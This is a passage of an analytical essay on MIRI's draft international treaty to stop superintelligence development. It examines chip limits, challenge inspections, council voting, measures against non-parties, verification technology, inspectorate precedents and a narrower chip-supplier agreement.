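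MIRI set the limit low, at 16 chips, so that even scattered clusters would be too slow for a banned run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own more. Members would have 120 days to list every larger cluster, with its location and serial numbers, and would update the list every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips. Under the timeline in an appendix, inspectors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day but have two years to reach those with 16 to 100, so the 120-day deadline looks optimistic for the smallest clusters.

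### Who inspects and who decides

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body coordinates the inspectors. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and officials can watch it and search departing vehicles in the meantime. In the earlier example, 40 workers could load 960 servers in that time but would have trouble getting the servers past the gate. Someone could still send a copy of the model over the network in 13 minutes.

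Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. That is generous next to the three or seven of the 1963 test-ban talks. With 26 flagged sites, and a 90% chance that the illicit one is among them, 20 random visits would find it with a probability of:

0.9 × (20 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.69, or 69%

The council decides by consensus, so either of the two countries with most of the world's AI chips could block any inspection on its own soil. No single member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can block an inspection this way.

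*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a different council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. A majority of the council can approve an inspection. The companion version also keeps developers' training declarations confidential unless the agency finds a breach, whereas the November draft passes everything to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. An Indian or Dutch developer would probably prefer the companion version, but the American and Chinese governments, whose participation both versions need, would probably prefer the November draft.

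MIRI argues that a small council can change the rules quickly as AI develops, but it can do so only when its two members, the United States and China, agree. Without consensus, the council also can't find that somebody has broken the agreement. Either member can still act alone on "credible evidence", and the council reviews the action afterwards. Since the review also seems to need consensus, either member could apparently veto a finding against itself.

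### What the draft does to outsiders

The draft would normally allow sales of AI chips between members, with tracking, and bar sales to non-parties. Chipmaking machines get stricter treatment even between members, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The draft also requires permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Read literally, that covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, which would make staying outside the agreement very expensive.

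Members must not help anyone do banned research, wherever it happens. Help includes funding, hosting, teaching and publishing as well as supplying chips. The rule is meant for cases such as a company in one country that hires a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third.

If these measures fail, members can take "protective actions". They should normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that they may sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb it. The acting state must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and other members promise not to retaliate.

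Suppose the example site is in a state that has not joined the agreement, and its owner takes about three days to train a translation model with 2 × 10^24 operations. The draft treats any unauthorised work above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the owner says it is for. The training would therefore expose the host state to protective actions, though members would still have to show that these were necessary and proportionate.

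A member can leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it must give up or disable all its declared clusters and chipmaking equipment, and afterwards it faces the same protective actions as any other state outside the agreement. A government that wanted to leave to train a large model would be unlikely to comply. If it expelled the inspectors instead, the example site would pass the 10^24 limit in a day and a half. MIRI acknowledges the difficulty and points to North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It lists stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Each country would then have to trust that neither the other country nor a hacker would use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

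### Can it work without everyone?

MIRI argues that the agreement can work without every country if the members control chips, chip factories and cloud access, but it does not think one country is enough. In late 2025 it estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, it estimated that someone else might catch up after a couple of years.

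China's membership matters most. If China joins, the members make practically all of the world's AI chips, and MIRI is right that an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce competitive ones. If China stays out, it could keep making its own chips and sell some to other non-parties. The United States and its allies could slow non-parties' AI programmes but couldn't cut off their chip supply. In practice, "partial membership" means nearly all the chipmakers plus most of the countries that already own a lot of chips.

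MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape anyway, and thinks this is probably too few to be a major concern. But even 10,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation, could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, 130 times the draft's threshold for a ban. MIRI expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips break, and at the failure rate used earlier it would lose about 9% a year.

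Better algorithms would more than make up for that. According to an estimate that MIRI uses, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the example site would be down to 15,000 working chips, but each operation would achieve 27 times as much:

15,000 × 27 ≈ 400,000

The site could then do what takes 400,000 chips today. To keep pace, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip.

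This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. MIRI admits that banning research is controversial and that it does not yet have a workable definition of restricted research. Denying chips to states outside the agreement would do little to limit such research. In early research that MIRI cites, about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test. However, MIRI argues that promising ideas still have to be proven at scale, and that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage.

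That reply assumes that people do the research. In its post, MIRI treated AI systems as not yet good enough to drive progress, and warned that verification would become harder once they were. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, an outsider with a stolen copy of a recent model can use it for AI research as well as offer it as a product. Members would also have to check what existing models were doing, which the draft largely avoids by concentrating on training. MIRI thinks the agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

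Researchers can move more easily than chips can. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and guesses that losing the best 500 would cut progress in algorithms to a third of its present rate. So a state outside the agreement that recruited a few dozen of them could gain a lot. To prevent this, the draft combines arrest warrants, travel restrictions and well-paid jobs in safer work. The jobs have a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful research. Tracking where researchers live and work is harder to defend, because human rights law lets people leave their own country, with exceptions for national security, and a government could easily abuse a list of people it wants to keep at home.

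A member could also cheat by paying for a laboratory in a non-party. This would break the duty not to assist, and MIRI expects interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblowers to deter it. But challenge inspections don't cover non-parties. If the example site were in one, funded by a member and using unregistered chips, the other members would have to find it from outside and then prove who was paying. Criminal groups can't sign a treaty. When a reader asked about drug cartels, MIRI replied that they would struggle to get the chips and the few people who know how to use them. That is plausible for training a leading model, but much less plausible for running a stolen one.

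### Paying outsiders to join

MIRI would rather bring non-parties into the agreement than punish them. Countries that joined could use the members' computing clusters for beneficial work, and poorer ones would get technical help. The founders would pay for most of the early monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services.

The price of satisfying a host that wants only rent is fairly modest. The example site would gross $245 million a year, so free use of a similar site would be worth about as much, and the host would take no risk. A university that needs chips for medical research might also be satisfied. The offer would not satisfy a government that wants to train its own large models, since training them is forbidden on every cluster on offer, or a government that wants to hurt a rival. Any host would also know that the members could withdraw the access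 later.

The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It banned trade in them with non-parties and later paid poorer countries to switch, and eventually every country joined. The precedent fits AI chips less well, because they have no good substitute and are in high demand from several armies, whereas companies soon had affordable substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, which no army wanted.

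MIRI hopes its proposed agreement will get at least as much support as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. A treaty can do a great deal of good despite four failures, but the same record would be a disaster under MIRI's view that superintelligence must not be built anywhere even once.

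### Acting against states that never agreed

A treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't accepted it. Members can refuse to sell chips to a non-party, since nobody has a general right to buy them, but they can't cancel its right not to be attacked. The members' promise to treat a protective action as legitimate wouldn't bind the host state, which could call the action aggression and ask its allies for help.

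MIRI replies that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so stopping it is self-defence, and that nobody should accept even a 10% chance of human extinction. It imagines leaders telling other countries to accept monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure, and calls this "verification at gunpoint". It also argues that writing these powers down makes them easier to limit. Governments already sabotage and bomb one another's weapons programmes without publishing what would make them stop.

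The strength of this reply depends on how many governments share the fear. If nearly all did, nearly all would sign, leaving few outsiders to coerce. There would be no treaty if none did. The hard case is in between, when the United States and China are frightened and, say, Brazil isn't. Brazil would then face the threat of force over a danger it doubts, on the word of two countries that had built most of the dangerous systems. It could join, but the council can amend the agreement without the other members' consent.

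The draft would have a stronger claim to authority over such countries if they had a vote, as in the companion version, and if breaching the training limit were not enough to justify force. Evidence that a project was close to something dangerous would be a better trigger, though much harder to get. MIRI uses the amount of computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

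MIRI concedes other drawbacks. Monitoring countries outside the agreement is expensive, especially for small members. Companies in those countries can undercut competitors that pay for compliance, and will lobby their governments not to join. A country that thinks it can win quickly may rush to build superintelligence, and others may then leave the agreement to race it. MIRI also accepts that a pause can't remove the risk entirely while some countries remain outside.

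### How soon inspectors could check the rules

Two reports from July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Verification for International AI Governance* (the Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues), examine whether inspectors could tell what a datacenter is doing. Both broadly conclude that much of the technology looks feasible but most of it isn't ready.

Three layers of the six-layer design are technical, and the other three depend on people. Security features inside the chips could record what they run. Taps on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips. Meters could measure power use. Inspectors could then compare the total with the jobs the operator had declared, and rerun a small part of each job to check the result. The chip features would reveal the most, but current versions can probably be hacked, and new chips take years to replace old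 ones. The best network taps would need redesigned equipment. Meters are easier to add to existing sites, but their measurements are less precise.

That imprecision matters a great deal under MIRI's limits. The example site can perform 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If the meters were wrong by 2%, the owner could hide:

0.02 × 7 × 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^24 operations

That is more than the whole banned amount. The six-layer design is for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it suits a treaty with a much higher limit. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner than any of the devices, but they work less well if AI takes over jobs that hundreds of people now do.

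Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether members could verify them now or after five years of serious effort. Members could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project, and agreements to share chips if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules about what datacenters compute should become verifiable after the five years. Detailed rules for AI weapons would still be very difficult to verify.

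Their method for datacenters avoids trusting the operator's own logs. A device on the network would make a mathematical fingerprint of all the traffic. Later, the operator would take the data to a neutral datacenter that both sides had built and guarded. Software there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprint, check it against the rules and release only the result. The devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, whereas new chip features would take several years. Nobody has yet built a neutral datacenter that two rival governments would trust with their secrets.

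If governments had started in July 2025, five years would take them to 2030. MIRI doesn't want to wait that long, so its draft relies on resident inspectors and switching off any chips the inspectors can't check. Based on Harack and colleagues' assessment, this could leave many datacenters switched off in the first few years.

Neither design does much about a site in a state outside the agreement. Chip features, cable taps, meters and interviews all need the host state's cooperation. Of the six layers, only spying can work fully without that cooperation.

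### Three inspectorates to copy

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, the two countries inspected each other without an international agency. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, employ international staff instead. The numbers below are approximate.

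| | INF Treaty | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Up to 200 on each side for site visits | 280, among 2,500 staff | Part of a staff of 500 |
| Sites | 130 Soviet, 30 American | More than 700 nuclear facilities, plus smaller locations | 5,000 industrial sites, plus 97 former weapons factories |
| Who judges a breach | Each government for itself | A board of 35 countries, which can go to the Security Council | A council of 41 countries and a conference of all members |

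Under the INF Treaty, once an inspection team named a declared site, the host had nine hours to get the team there. Up to 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each government trusted the results because its own people had collected them. But the inspections ended as planned in 2001, after 13 years. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

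Stationing two American and two Chinese resident inspectors at each of the 500 datacenters above 10 MW would take 2,000 people, seven times the number of inspectors the IAEA has, without covering any smaller sites. Factory gates are a better place to station them, because 30 at each of the fewer than 20 factories that matter for advanced chips would come to under 600.

The OPCW's routine inspections would be far too rare, because the example site needs only 35 hours to break MIRI's ban. The OPCW makes about 240 industrial inspections a year, so an average site waits some 20 years for one, though inspectors visit riskier sites much more often. The IAEA partly solves this problem by leaving equipment at nuclear sites. According to figures in MIRI's draft, it has more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals in place. A camera can show that nobody has removed a server, but not what the server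 is computing.

In a third country, international staff would probably be more welcome than a joint American and Chinese team, and less likely to take trade secrets home to a competitor. They would still need intelligence from national governments to know where to look, as the IAEA has needed it in Iran and North Korea. A reasonable compromise would use American and Chinese teams in each other's countries and an international agency everywhere else.

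### An agreement among suppliers only

A much narrower agreement would regulate who gets AI chips but not restrict members' own AI work. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could start it. It need not be a treaty. Since the 1970s, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which MIRI's draft cites as a precedent for its export rules, have instead followed common guidelines under their own national laws.

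The members would agree on one list of controlled chips and equipment, and on one set of questions for buyers, including who will rent the chips. They would keep a shared register of serial numbers. If one member refused a sale for fear of diversion, the others would consult it before selling to the same customer, as nuclear suppliers already do with some goods. Buyers of large clusters would accept visits as a condition of sale. The threshold for visits could be near 760 H100s, the American limit for remote access, because the agreement would not aim to prevent training on as few as 16 chips.

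The owner of the example site would then have to explain an order for 20,000 chips to a group of governments that shared information. If the host later refused a visit, all of them could stop deliveries and repairs on the same day. They wouldn't need to prove that the site was training anything dangerous, or claim any authority over the host beyond the terms it had accepted when it bought the chips. This avoids most of the legal trouble with protective actions. It also avoids the hardest verification problem, because members would check where chips went and who used them, not every calculation.

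Supplier groups' restrictions sometimes fail. CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, failed to stop Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and a Norwegian company from selling equipment that could help make quieter submarine propellers. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from one of its main rules, largely because the United States wanted it to. Both groups decided by consensus, which lets a single member block a decision, so an AI version should let a large majority suspend sales to a customer.

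China would again be hard to include. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, so rivals can belong to the same supplier group, but it has no obvious reason to join a chip group whose members refuse to sell to it. It might be easier to get a separate promise from the Chinese government not to supply any site used to attack other countries' hospitals or banks, in return for the same promise from the other governments.

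A supplier agreement does nothing about a dangerous system in a member's own datacenters. MIRI therefore thinks it addresses the wrong problem, because the companies closest to superintelligence are in the countries that would run the group. The agreement does suit a government worried mainly about smuggled chips in a willing host state, and most of the necessary laws already exist. It could also be a first step towards a larger agreement, since MIRI's own staged plan begins with tracking hardware and later inspectors could start from a register built to catch smugglers.
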